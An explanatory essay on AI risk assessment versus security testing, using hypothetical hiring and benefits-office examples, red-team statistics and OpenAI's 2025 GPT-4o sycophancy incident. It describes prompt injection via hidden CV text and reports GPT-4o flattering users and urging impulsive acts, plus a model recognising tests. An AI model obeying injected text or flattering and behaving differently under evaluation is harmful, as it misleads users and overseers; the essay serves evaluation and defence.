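# AI risk assessment beyond security testing: deployment, fairness, compliance and effects on society

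## Security tests and risk assessments

An organisation can examine an artificial intelligence (AI) system in two ways before relying on it. In a security test, testers try to find ways an attacker could misuse, manipulate or steal from the system. In a risk assessment, assessors identify the harms that a particular use of the system could cause, estimate how likely and how severe they are, and judge whether they are acceptable. The two overlap because attacks are one cause of harm, but many harms involve no attacker. A tool that works as its makers intended can still reject a qualified job applicant or serve one group worse than another.

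Security tests and risk assessments apply to a wide range of technology. *Executive Summary* (2023), which opens a risk framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an AI system as any machine-based system that pursues given objectives by producing predictions, recommendations, decisions or similar outputs. This includes spam filters, chatbots and programs that score loan applications.

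### Models, systems and deployments

The phrase "the AI" can refer to a model, a system or a deployment, and examining one does not cover the others. A model is the part that learns from data, such as a language model, which takes in text and produces more text. A system is what people operate. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes most AI systems, from chatbots to self-driving cars, as one or more models inside many layers of traditional software. A deployment is a system in use in a particular place and for a particular purpose, with its own staff and its own group of people affected by it.

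In a hypothetical example, an employer receives 10,000 job applications a year and uses an AI tool, bought from a software company, to shortlist 2,000 of them. Of the applicants, 6,000 belong to group A and 4,000 to group B, and the groups differ in a legally protected trait, such as sex or ethnicity. The model is the component that scores the applications, the system is the whole product, including its upload page, database and ranking screen, and the deployment is this employer's use of the product to fill these jobs.

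The software company is the developer, which builds the system, and the employer is the deployer, which uses it on real people or tasks. The applicants are affected persons because the output affects their lives, even though most of them will never see the ranking screen. In *Framing Risk* (2023), NIST observes that developers often don't know how customers may use a system, while deployers may not recognise that their use carries risks the developer never considered. For example, the software company may have had office jobs in mind, and if the employer uses the system to hire lorry drivers, neither may have checked whether the scores are meaningful for that job.

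It follows that the sophistication of a model is a poor guide to the risk of using it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, makes this point in a framework for its bank examiners. A simple rules-based agent with authority to start payments, the OCC (2026) notes, could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. (The OCC writes "super intelligence" where most people write AI. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, explains that a White House order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to change the term, and that existing legal definitions stayed as they were for the time being.)

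### How a security test works

Testers first decide what to protect, and from whom. Security specialists traditionally group the things that can go wrong under three aims: confidentiality (only authorised people can see the data), integrity (nobody can improperly alter the data or the system's behaviour) and availability (the system works when its users need it). Sinha and colleagues hold that these aims still fit AI, and that AI adds new assets to protect, including training data and model weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves). In the hiring example, the assets include the applicants' files and the integrity of the ranking.

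The choice of attacker matters as much. An applicant who can only upload a CV poses a different threat from an employee with a password, or from a thief who has copied the model and can study it for as long as they like. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks organised partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

Once the assets and attackers are identified, the testers write attack scenarios and try them. One tester might add a line of white text to a CV that instructs the model to rank that CV first. This is prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that a language model reads, and it threatens integrity. Another might probe the tool to find out whether a certain person's record was in the training data. This is called membership inference, and it threatens confidentiality. A third might flood the upload page until it stops responding.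 The testers record which attempts succeeded and under what conditions, and the engineers repair what they can. The testers then attack again to check whether the repairs work.

*AI security testing* is a guide from OWASP, a non-profit body that publishes free advice on software security. Its general procedure has eight steps, from defining the scope to retesting after the fixes. In one of the later steps, called "risk assessment", the testers document the weaknesses they found and the resulting risks. This step covers only the risks from attacks, though readers of a security report could mistake it for an assessment of the system's use as a whole.

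Security flaws are harder to fix in AI models than in ordinary software. Engineers can often fix ordinary software with a small change to the code, but many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, according to Sinha and colleagues. They point to images altered to fool a classifier, a problem researchers have studied for over a decade with little progress. In such cases, developers have to add protections around the model. The software company in the example might strip hidden text from every CV before the model reads it, but it could not promise that the model would ignore such text if it arrived by another route.

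### Red teams and the search for harmful output

The people who carry out such attacks are often called a red team. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces the term's popularity in the United States to Cold War military simulations, in which the enemy side was red and the home side blue. Security professionals adopted the term for staged break-ins to buildings and networks, and AI developers borrowed it from them.

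The meaning of "red team" widened as the term moved from security into AI. At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, thousands of people signed up to test eight large language models in an event that the White House co-hosted. One challenge was to make a model reveal a (fake) credit card number, which is a breach of confidentiality in the traditional security sense. Another was to make a model confidently give a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. There the output itself is the failure, even though no one steals anything and no system goes down. In AI, a red team is a group of people or programs that act as adversaries to find failures, which may include harmful or biased output as well as security breaches.

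Sinha and colleagues describe the same widening in terms of who is harmed. Conventional red teams mostly look for harm to organisations, such as lost money or reputation, whereas AI red teams also look for harm to a product's users, including to their mental health. The two traditions have had little contact. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on conventional ones. In those papers, no conventional team attacked an AI component, and no AI team reported the preparatory stages that conventional teams treat as routine, such as scanning a system for weak points. "Red-teaming" can therefore refer to quite different work. CSET regards red-teaming, under any definition, as one phase of a broader testing process.

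Red teams now search for a wider range of harms, including some that risk assessments also examine. They still search as an adversary would, by trying to provoke failures. Risk assessment covers how often those failures occur unprovoked and how they affect people.

### How a risk assessment works

In a risk assessment, the assessor starts by describing what the system is for, who will operate it, whom its output will affect, and what happens after it produces that output. For the employer, this includes facts that testing the software could not reveal, such as whether recruiters ever open any of the 8,000 applications that the tool leaves off the shortlist, or whether a rejected applicant can request another review.

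The next step is to list possible harms, including those with causes other than attacks. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), where more than 400 participants discussed what to do when AI goes wrong, covered harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions as well as attacks on AI systems. In the hiring example, the list might include suitable people missing out, one group faring worse than another, and a leak of applicants' files.

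Each harm then needs two estimates, its likelihood and its severity. Severity counts how deep the harm goes, how many people it reaches and whether anyone can undo it. Evidence for the estimates can come from past uses of similar systems, public reports of incidents and people outside the team, all of which NIST recommends. NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, without saying how to combine them. The simplest way is to multiply the two for each harm and add up the results:

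Expected harm = (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂) + … + (pₙ × sₙ) = Σ pᵢsᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that harm i occurs over some fixed period and sᵢ is its severity if it does. The sum holds even if the harms are not independent, as long as the list includes no injury twice.

Suppose, again with made-up figures, that the assessor assigns one unit of severity to each suitable applicant whom the tool wrongly leaves out and one unit to each applicant whose file leaks. If the tool is certain to leave out 100 suitable people a year, that harm contributes 1 × 100 = 100 units. A leak of all 10,000 files with a yearly probability of 1 in 100 also contributes 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 units. The total is 200. This result depends on a subjective judgment that a lost chance of a job and a leaked file are equally severe. The calculation also gives regular mistakes the same weight as a rare disaster, though an employer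 that can absorb the mistakes might not survive the leak.

The more serious defect is that the sum does not show who bears the harm. If the 100 people wrongly left out are 60 from group A and 40 from group B, 1 in 100 applicants from each group is affected. If all 100 come from group B, 1 in 40 of that group's applicants is affected and nobody in group A is. Expected harm is 200 units in both cases. The total also does not show that the employer gets the savings while the applicants bear the losses. NIST cautions that harms may affect subgroups differently, and that the people harmed are not always users of the system. To show these differences, an assessor has to report the harm for each group, beside the total or in place of it.

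Some harms cannot be quantified, and many organisations rate them instead with a risk matrix, a grid of words such as "unlikely" and "severe". According to NIST, being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low.

The assessor then adds safeguards and estimates the risk again. Some safeguards make a harm less likely, such as having a recruiter check a sample of rejected applications for mistakes. Others make it less severe, such as a right of appeal that lets a wrongly rejected applicant back in before the job is filled. The risk that remains is called the residual risk. Someone has to judge whether it is acceptable, preferably against an acceptance criterion, which is a limit set before testing began. They should also compare the tool with what the employer would do without it. If recruiters used to miss 150 suitable people a year, a tool that misses 100 is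 an improvement, but if they used to miss 20, it makes things worse. NIST notes that such human baselines are difficult to establish because AI systems perform different tasks from people and perform them differently.

The decision can be to deploy the system, deploy it with restrictions, or drop the plan. If the system is deployed, the assessment continues, because laboratory measurements may not match what happens in real use. The mix of applicants changes, recruiters come to trust the ranking too much, and the developer releases a new version. When monitoring detects such changes, the assessor revisits the estimates.

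### The four functions of the NIST framework

Organisations can use NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which divides AI risk management into four functions. NIST is currently revising the framework.

The Govern function applies to the whole organisation. It covers accountability for decisions, staff training, keeping an inventory of the AI systems in use, and retiring systems safely. NIST wants executive leadership to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, so that they do not fall to individual engineers by default.

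Map establishes the context: the system's purpose, its users, the laws that apply, the setting, and the likely effects on people inside and outside the organisation. Afterwards, the organisation should know enough to make an initial "go/no-go decision". It can therefore end a project before any testing if the use itself is a bad idea.

Organisations gather the evidence in the Measure function. NIST asks them to test the system under conditions similar to those of the deployment, involve experts who did not build it, and record the risks they cannot or will not measure. "Security and resilience" is one of thirteen entries in the part of this function on evaluating the system. Other entries include safety, privacy, fairness and environmental impact.

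Under Manage, the organisation first uses the evidence to determine whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. It then ranks the risks and decides whether to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each serious one. It also documents the residual risk for buyers and users, and gives someone the means and the responsibility to switch the system off.

Most users would start with the map function once govern is in place, but NIST presents the functions as neither a checklist nor a fixed sequence. NIST also does not set an acceptable level of risk, so two employers could both follow the framework and reach opposite decisions about the same hiring tool. The framework does make clear that security is one part of a wider risk assessment. Similarly, cybersecurity and testing are two of the sixteen components in the OCC's framework for examiners, which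 also include permitted use, privacy and compliance. NIST has also drafted a separate security profile for AI, and KPMG (2026) reports that the agency envisions organisations using it together with the risk framework.

### What ISO/IEC 42005 adds

NIST's map function covers effects on people in two short entries, while the international standard ISO/IEC 42005 is devoted entirely to them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard in May 2025. It covers impact assessments, which examine effects on individuals, groups and society rather than on the organisation, either as part of a risk assessment or as a separate document. The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), defines an impact assessment as a formal, documented process.

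An impact assessment mainly adds the viewpoint of the people affected. Where a company's ordinary list of risks might record a wrongful rejection as a possible lawsuit or bad publicity, an impact assessment records that a person did not get an interview, whether or not that person would ever sue. The organisation then uses these findings in its wider risk assessment. The impact assessment should also cover benefits, and *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a summary by the law firm CMS, adds that the assessor should evaluate how large and how likely each impact is.

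ISO/IEC also ask organisations to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the developer did not intend but that results from the predictable behaviour of intended users. This misuse need not be malicious. For example, a busy recruiter might treat the tool's score as a final decision when the developer meant it only for initial sorting. A security tester looking for intruders could easily miss this, because the recruiter has a valid password.

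Much of the rest concerns timing and responsibility. The organisation should name who sets the scope of the assessment, who talks to the people concerned and how approval works. It may use a short preliminary check to decide which systems need a full assessment, provided it writes down what counts as high-risk. It should consider a new assessment when the intended use, users, data, system performance or law changes, and carry it out before the change takes effect. If the employer decided to use the same tool for promotions, the old assessment would not automatically apply, even if the code had not changed.

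CMS describes the standard as guidance that does not require certification, with a template and a classification of harms and benefits in its annexes. A completed template is therefore only weak evidence that an organisation followed the standard well.

### The two activities side by side

| | Security test | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can an attacker make the system misbehave, or take something from it? | Whom could this use harm, how badly and how often, and should it go ahead? |
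| Unit examined | A model or a system, with its defences | A deployment, including its purpose, staff and affected persons |
| Who takes part | Security specialists, red teams, engineers | Managers, lawyers, experts in the field of use, the developer, affected persons |
| Result | The attacks that worked, the fixes, and the outcome of the retest | The harms with their estimates, the safeguards, the residual risk and a decision |
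| Who acts on it | Mostly engineers, who repair the system | Executives, who approve, restrict or refuse the use |

Findings from a security test can inform a risk assessment, but they usually need further work first. For example, testers might report that hidden text in a CV gets a weak application onto the shortlist in 3 attempts out of 10. This success rate helps the assessor estimate how many honest applicants would lose their places to cheats, but that number also depends on how many of the 10,000 applicants would try the trick. If 100 did, about 30 would get through, and if 1,000 did, about 300. To estimate how many would try, the assessor needs information about the applicants, who were not part of the test.

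## What a passed security test shows

Suppose the software company fixes the hidden-text fault. Its testers then submit 1,000 more CVs with hidden instructions, and none of the instructions gets a weak application onto the shortlist. The tool has passed, and the employer must decide whether this justifies using it on real applicants.

A passed security test does not by itself show that an employer should use a hiring tool, for four separate reasons. The testers tried a limited number of attacks, so they may have missed a rarer weakness. They looked for harm caused by attackers, but ordinary use can cause harm too. They examined only the software, while applicants will face a whole hiring process. And a perfectly secure tool may still be useless or unnecessary, or violate applicants' rights. A million more failed attacks would make a hidden weakness less likely, but the employer would know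 no more about whether the tool picks good candidates.

### How much 1,000 failed attacks can rule out

Let p be the probability that a single attack succeeds. Assume that p is the same for every attack and that the attacks are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the chances of the next. Each attack fails with probability 1 − p, so n attacks all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean result becomes. By convention, statisticians take as the upper bound the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

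(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is close when p is small. The result, called the rule of three, is that after n attempts without a success, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n.

For the hiring tool, 1,000 failed attacks give a 95% upper bound of 3/1,000, or 0.3%, on the attack success rate. At that rate, about 30 attacks would succeed if all 10,000 applications contained such an attack, and the expected number would be 0.3 if only 100 did. The true rate could also be zero. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 0.3%, every attack would fail in fewer than 1 in 20 such tests, not that the tool has a 95% chance of being safe.

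Doctors have used this rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications in a series of operations. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical studies, adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. The same question applies to the hiring tool. If the testers checked only whether a weak application reached the shortlist, they would have missed an attack that pushed a strong rival off it.

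Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to AI. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that refuses all of them could still have a failure rate of up to 0.57%. Kaur also calculates how often a flawed system would pass by luck:

| True failure rate | Chance of a clean result in 520 attempts | In 2,100 attempts | In 10,000 attempts |
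|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | below 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

A pass is therefore good evidence against common failures but poor evidence against rare ones. Kaur stresses the first point in response to critics who regard safety benchmarks as nearly worthless. A system that fails 1 time in 200 is about 14 times as likely to get through 520 attempts without a failure as one that fails 1 time in 100. A system that fails 1 time in 2,000 is only 1.3 times as likely to do so as one that fails 1 time in 1,000, so a clean result hardly helps to tell those two systems apart.

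Whether rare failures matter depends on how heavily people use the system. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a model may respond safely throughout a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, even if it doesn't do so during the test. From the highest of these probabilities, they forecast failures across up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested. Such a forecast can be too low when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks, according to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026).

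### Attackers who learn from failure

The rule of three assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, and attackers who adapt break both assumptions. An applicant whose white text fails might next hide the instruction in the file's metadata, then in a photograph. If one version works and the applicant posts it on a forum, hundreds of others can copy it. The success rate could rise from near zero to near 100% within a week, without any change to the tool. The 0.3% bound applies only to the mix of attacks that the testers used.

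Skilled testers adapt too, so their attempts are hard to count. In Kaur's analysis, an expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the result of the last, has run only one trial. With n = 1, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 95%, which rules out almost nothing. Ten campaigns by different testers who shared no notes would lower the bound to about 26%, but it would apply to the success rate per campaign rather than per CV.

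A failed attack campaign can still be strong evidence that a system is acceptable if the testers know how well their method works. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, so a single failure is nine times as likely with an acceptable system as with an unsafe one. If the campaign instead broke 85% of acceptable systems, a failure would be only one and a half times as likely. Testers can estimate how often a campaign breaks unsafe systems by running it on a system they know to be vulnerable. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such systems but almost none publish the results.

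Near-copies cause a similar problem even when nobody adapts. Suppose the testers made their 1,000 CVs from 40 templates, with 25 small variations of each. If one variation fails, the others from that template will probably fail too, so the test provides less information than 1,000 independent attempts would. A standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variations per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With a modest correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 attempts provide as much information as about 294 independent ones. The bound rises to roughly 1%, or about 100 successes in 10,000 applications instead of 30. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation, but positive correlation certainly raises the bound.

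### Coverage and repeatability of red teams

A tester can also miss a real weakness. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 automated attacks on a single target with known flaws. An attacker running on the model Gemini Flash-Lite fully exploited the target in 85% of its runs, and one running on GPT-4o-mini in 56%. An organisation that ran the weaker attacker once would have had a 44% chance of missing the full exploit. Four runs would cut that chance to below 4% if they were independent. However, the weaker attacker took 98 different routes in 100 runs, so it could uncover more ways in.

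The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), notes that research has cast doubt on whether red-teaming gives reliable and reproducible results. The outcome can depend heavily on who is on the team, what instructions they receive, how many rounds of attack they carry out and which tools the model can use. Bengio and colleagues conclude that a failure to find risks does not imply that the risks are low, particularly when the team had limited access or resources.

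Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, show how coverage becomes uneven. They studied six early exercises, including those for GPT-4 and the first two versions of Claude, using what the organisers had made public. Crowdsourced testers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easiest to provoke, so harder areas could go untested. Two of the better-resourced exercises ran for six or seven months before release, and experts explored different risks in more detail.

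All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Developers proposed or made changes to reduce the harms, so the releases were not necessarily wrong, but outsiders often could not tell whether those changes were enough. Feffer and colleagues accept that red-teaming is useful, but they think treating it as the answer to every concern about a model verges on "security theater", visible precautions that reassure people more than they protect them.

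Red-team results are also difficult to compare. Many reports give an attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked, but a lower rate does not necessarily mean a safer system. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. For the first method, the study's researchers took up to 392 responses to each harmful request and judged the most promising one. For the second, they took one response. Even if a request succeeds only 1% of the time, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 tries will succeed. Much of the difference between the two rates could therefore come from the number of tries.

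The judge, usually another AI model that decides whether an attack worked, can also distort the measured success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems for which the true success rate is 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time. The judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%, and a buyer could wrongly conclude that the second system is safer.

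Organisations could reduce these problems by publishing how many attempts they made, how many succeeded and what they counted as one attempt, but they rarely do. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

### Harm without an attacker

Better attack testing would still miss harms that need no attacker. Suppose the hiring tool learned from the employer's past decisions, and recruiters used to reject people who had taken several years off to care for a relative. The tool would give such people low scores while working as designed. It would keep the files confidential, nobody would have altered the ranking, and the service would be available all day.

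*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why red teams can miss such cases. The researchers interviewed 22 practitioners who create or evaluate the prompt sets that red teams use. The field usually pictures a threat as a malicious person or an unexpected query, a habit inherited from military and security work. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that the practitioners' ideas of risk lead them to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and the particular user. For example, a single reply may look harmless to a tester even though a long series of similar replies harms someone who relies on them.

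### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that ChatGPT then ran on, caused this kind of trouble. It made the model sycophantic, which means that it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, which raised concerns about mental health and emotional dependence.

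OpenAI had several kinds of checks. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Experts also talked to each new model in what staff called "vibe checks". The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and the company also tested answers on high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. It added red-teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new products. Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions in real use. It looked at their ratings, preferences and how they used the product.

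The automated tests of the GPT-4o update generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no launch test measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, despite the unease of a few experts, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

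The A/B test was a poor way to settle the question, because people often enjoy sycophantic answers. The update had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company then used similar ratings to help decide whether to release the update.

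The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reported that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the model "too sycophantic and annoying". According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so even a few days of bad behaviour could reach many of them.

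The harm the update did is harder to estimate. *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, from The Decoder, summarises a *New York Times* investigation that identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. Those cases concern ChatGPT in general, and the summary does not link them to the few days this update was live.

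Afterwards, OpenAI said it would consider blocking a launch over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It started adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates and said it would announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations.

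Broader pre-release testing failed here. Nobody had attacked the model, and the update would have passed even a flawless security test. Testing for more than attacks is not enough by itself. OpenAI did so, but it had no measure of this particular harm and gave too little weight to the people who sensed that something was wrong.

### Red teams that look for bias

A defender of security testing could reply, with some justification, that AI red teams already look for harmful and biased output. In all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, red teams found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. A red team for the hiring tool could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, and might well find a pair with different scores. This would narrow the gap between testing for attacks and testing for ordinary harms.

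But such a search shows that a failure can happen, not how often it does. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this use of red-teaming as an "existence proof", which can be valuable without measuring anything. If the red team tried thousands of pairs and reported the worst one, the employer would learn that names can affect scores, but not whether this happens to 3 applicants a year or 3,000, or whether group B as a whole fares worse than group A. Answering those questions requires measuring results across a representative set of applications.

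*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, shows how much the choice of test cases matters. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a user message. A new model wrote the next reply, and another model graded it for misbehaviour. The researchers compared forecasts from this method with forecasts from prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. Where the rate of a harm changed by at least half after release, forecasts from the ordinary conversations were right about the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts, which is little better than chance.

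The method has its own weaknesses. One misbehaviour was 21 times as common in GPT-5.4 as Williams and colleagues had forecast, and their forecasts for that model were no better overall than assuming that each rate would match its predecessor's. Still, the study gives a good reason not to treat the results of a deliberately difficult test as a forecast of everyday behaviour.

### The tool and the hiring process

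Even a test that measures frequencies may not cover the product as the employer uses it. The software company tests its product on its own computers, with default settings and testers who read every score. The employer might connect it to other databases or have it send rejection emails automatically. Testers would log a strange score, but at the employer the same score could keep someone from getting a job if recruiters never open the 8,000 applications that miss the shortlist.

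Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that this is a general weakness of current practice. They say AI red teams concentrate on flaws in individual models and neglect how models, users and surroundings interact. They recommend examining a system from first idea to retirement, with a team that includes lawyers, ethicists and experts in the field where the system is used. An employer that followed this advice would close much of the gap, but its red teaming would then be close to a risk assessment.

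Test inputs can also differ from real ones. Kaur compared two public sets of attack prompts with 9,089 queries that people had sent to chatbots. The prompts within a set were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This is partly intentional, since attacks are supposed to differ from ordinary traffic, and Kaur cautions that the prompts might still resemble real attacks. But passing a test on these prompts gives little information about ordinary use.

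A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, depending on the type, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions. It labelled replayed conversations as tests at a rate much closer to that for real ones. A model that can recognise a test won't necessarily behave differently in it, but its good behaviour there is less convincing.

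### Whether the tool is worth using

If the employer closed every gap described so far, it would know that nobody could manipulate the tool, during testing or in use. It would still not know whether the tool was any good. A program that ignored every CV and picked 2,000 names at random would resist prompt injection perfectly, because nothing an applicant wrote could affect the draw, but it would be useless for finding suitable people.

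The employer also needs to know whether it needs AI for this task at all. If the main requirement is a lorry licence, one question on the application form might sort most applicants, with fewer ways to go wrong. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to raise this point at the very start of a project. By the time of a security test, the organisation has usually paid for the system and has a reason not to ask whether it needs it.

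A secure and useful tool can still treat people in ways they have a right to object to. A job applicant, for example, might have a legal claim to an explanation or to a decision made by a human. More attack testing cannot settle such a claim, because it depends on the law and on what the employer owes the people it judges. An organisation therefore makes a mistake when it uses the security test as its last check before launch and treats a pass as permission to go ahead.

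### Why security testing remains necessary

The security test is still necessary because the rest of a risk assessment relies on it. An employer might measure the tool's errors carefully and find that both groups fare equally well. But if an employee with a stolen password can reorder the shortlist, or if hidden text decides who gets on it, those measurements no longer apply to the system the employer is running. A leak of applicants' files is also very hard to undo, even if the ranking was fair.

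Attack testing can also find failures that a sample of ordinary use would miss. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million, and they recommend other methods for such risks. An attacker can search for the rare input that causes such a failure rather than wait for it to come up by chance, then send it as often as they like.

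A failed security test is also easier to act on than a passed one. If a tester can reliably get a weak application onto the shortlist with a line of hidden text, the employer can ask the software company for a fix without knowing how many applicants would try it. It can delay the launch until a retest, then estimate the remaining risk.

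## Describing the use and choosing the harms to examine

Before assessors can estimate any harm, they have to write down what the organisation will do with the system. The hiring tool had one use, but an organisation can license a general-purpose language model and use it for several tasks. Suppose clerks at a benefits office use such a model to draft replies to routine emails. The office also uses it to score the 20,000 benefit claims it handles each year by how likely each one is to contain a mistake or a lie. Investigators check the 2,000 highest-scoring claims, and the office stops paying those claimants during the check, which takes six weeks on average.

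Both uses rely on the same model but need very different assessments. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), risks can depend on how people use a system, who operates it and the social context around it. The OCC's framework likewise starts with "defined purpose and permitted use" before classifying the risk.

### What the description contains

The assessor first states the intended purpose precisely enough to show when a use falls outside it, for example "choose 2,000 claims a year for a manual check" rather than "help with claims". The assessor then adds the misuse that the office can reasonably foresee, such as a manager reusing the scores to decide who gets a hardship loan.

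The decision that follows an output can matter more than the output. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 claims contain errors. The other 1,600 claimants did nothing wrong, but together they miss 9,600 weekly payments. If the office kept paying people during the check, they would miss none, even though the model would make the same mistakes.

Most of the people affected never use the system. They include the claimants, their children, landlords who don't receive the rent, and people who decide not to apply because they have heard that payments can stop without warning. An assessor can find them by asking who has to wait and who has to pay at each step after the score. Thompson, in *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, a presentation for NIST, describes groups with high vulnerability to AI risks and little responsibility for them as "dependent on others". The claimants fit this description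 because they can't choose the model or change the payment rule.

The assessor also needs to know how the staff work. Eight investigators would each have about one claim per working day, which leaves time to read the file, whereas two would each have about four and would probably rely more on the score.

Lastly, the description covers the process the system replaces. For example, officers may have picked claims at random and sometimes noticed, while reading a file, that a claimant was entitled to more money. Replacing random selection with a model that flags only suspicious claims would unintentionally end this benefit.

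| | Drafting emails | Ranking claims |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable misuse | A clerk sends a draft without reading it | An investigator treats the score as proof |
| Decision that follows | What to write in a reply | Whose payments stop |
| Affected people who never use the system | People who receive the emails | Claimants, their families and landlords, people who decide not to apply |
| Staff who act on the output | Clerks, who can rewrite a draft | Investigators, who see the score before the file |
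| Process replaced | Standard letters | Random checks, during which payments continued |
| Main harms to examine | Wrong advice, disclosure of personal details | Lost income, unequal treatment, wrongful accusations, no effective appeal |

The email assistant will usually need a much shorter assessment, but that depends on what the emails are about. If clerks also use it to explain decisions, a draft that gives the wrong deadline could cause someone to lose the right to appeal.

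### How far the assessment should reach

Researchers call an arrangement of people, rules and software a sociotechnical system. The benefits office shows why it makes sense to assess the whole system. Honest claimants lose income mainly because of the rule that stops payments during a check. An engineer who examined only the model would miss that rule and try to reduce the harm by making the scores more accurate. If this raised the number of real errors among the 2,000 claims from 400 to 600, it would spare 200 honest claimants the loss of income, whereas changing the rule would spare all 1,600.

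Safeguards on separate parts may also be less effective in practice than they seem. The developer might display a warning that scores are not proof, and the office might require an investigator to sign off each case. Investigators who are short of time and see the same warning on every screen may click past it and sign.

Critics of such wide assessments can object that they take a lot of work and are hard to standardise. A developer can test a model once and share the result with every customer. If 300 benefits offices each spent 20 working days on their own assessment, they would use 6,000 days, many of them on the same questions. Two offices could also reach different findings about the same product, and a regulator might not be able to tell whether this was because the offices differed or the assessors did. It is also unclear where an assessment should stop, since a claimant's hardship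 also depends on rents and wages that no benefits office controls. Some dangers barely depend on the office, and if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, its developer is better placed to deal with that.

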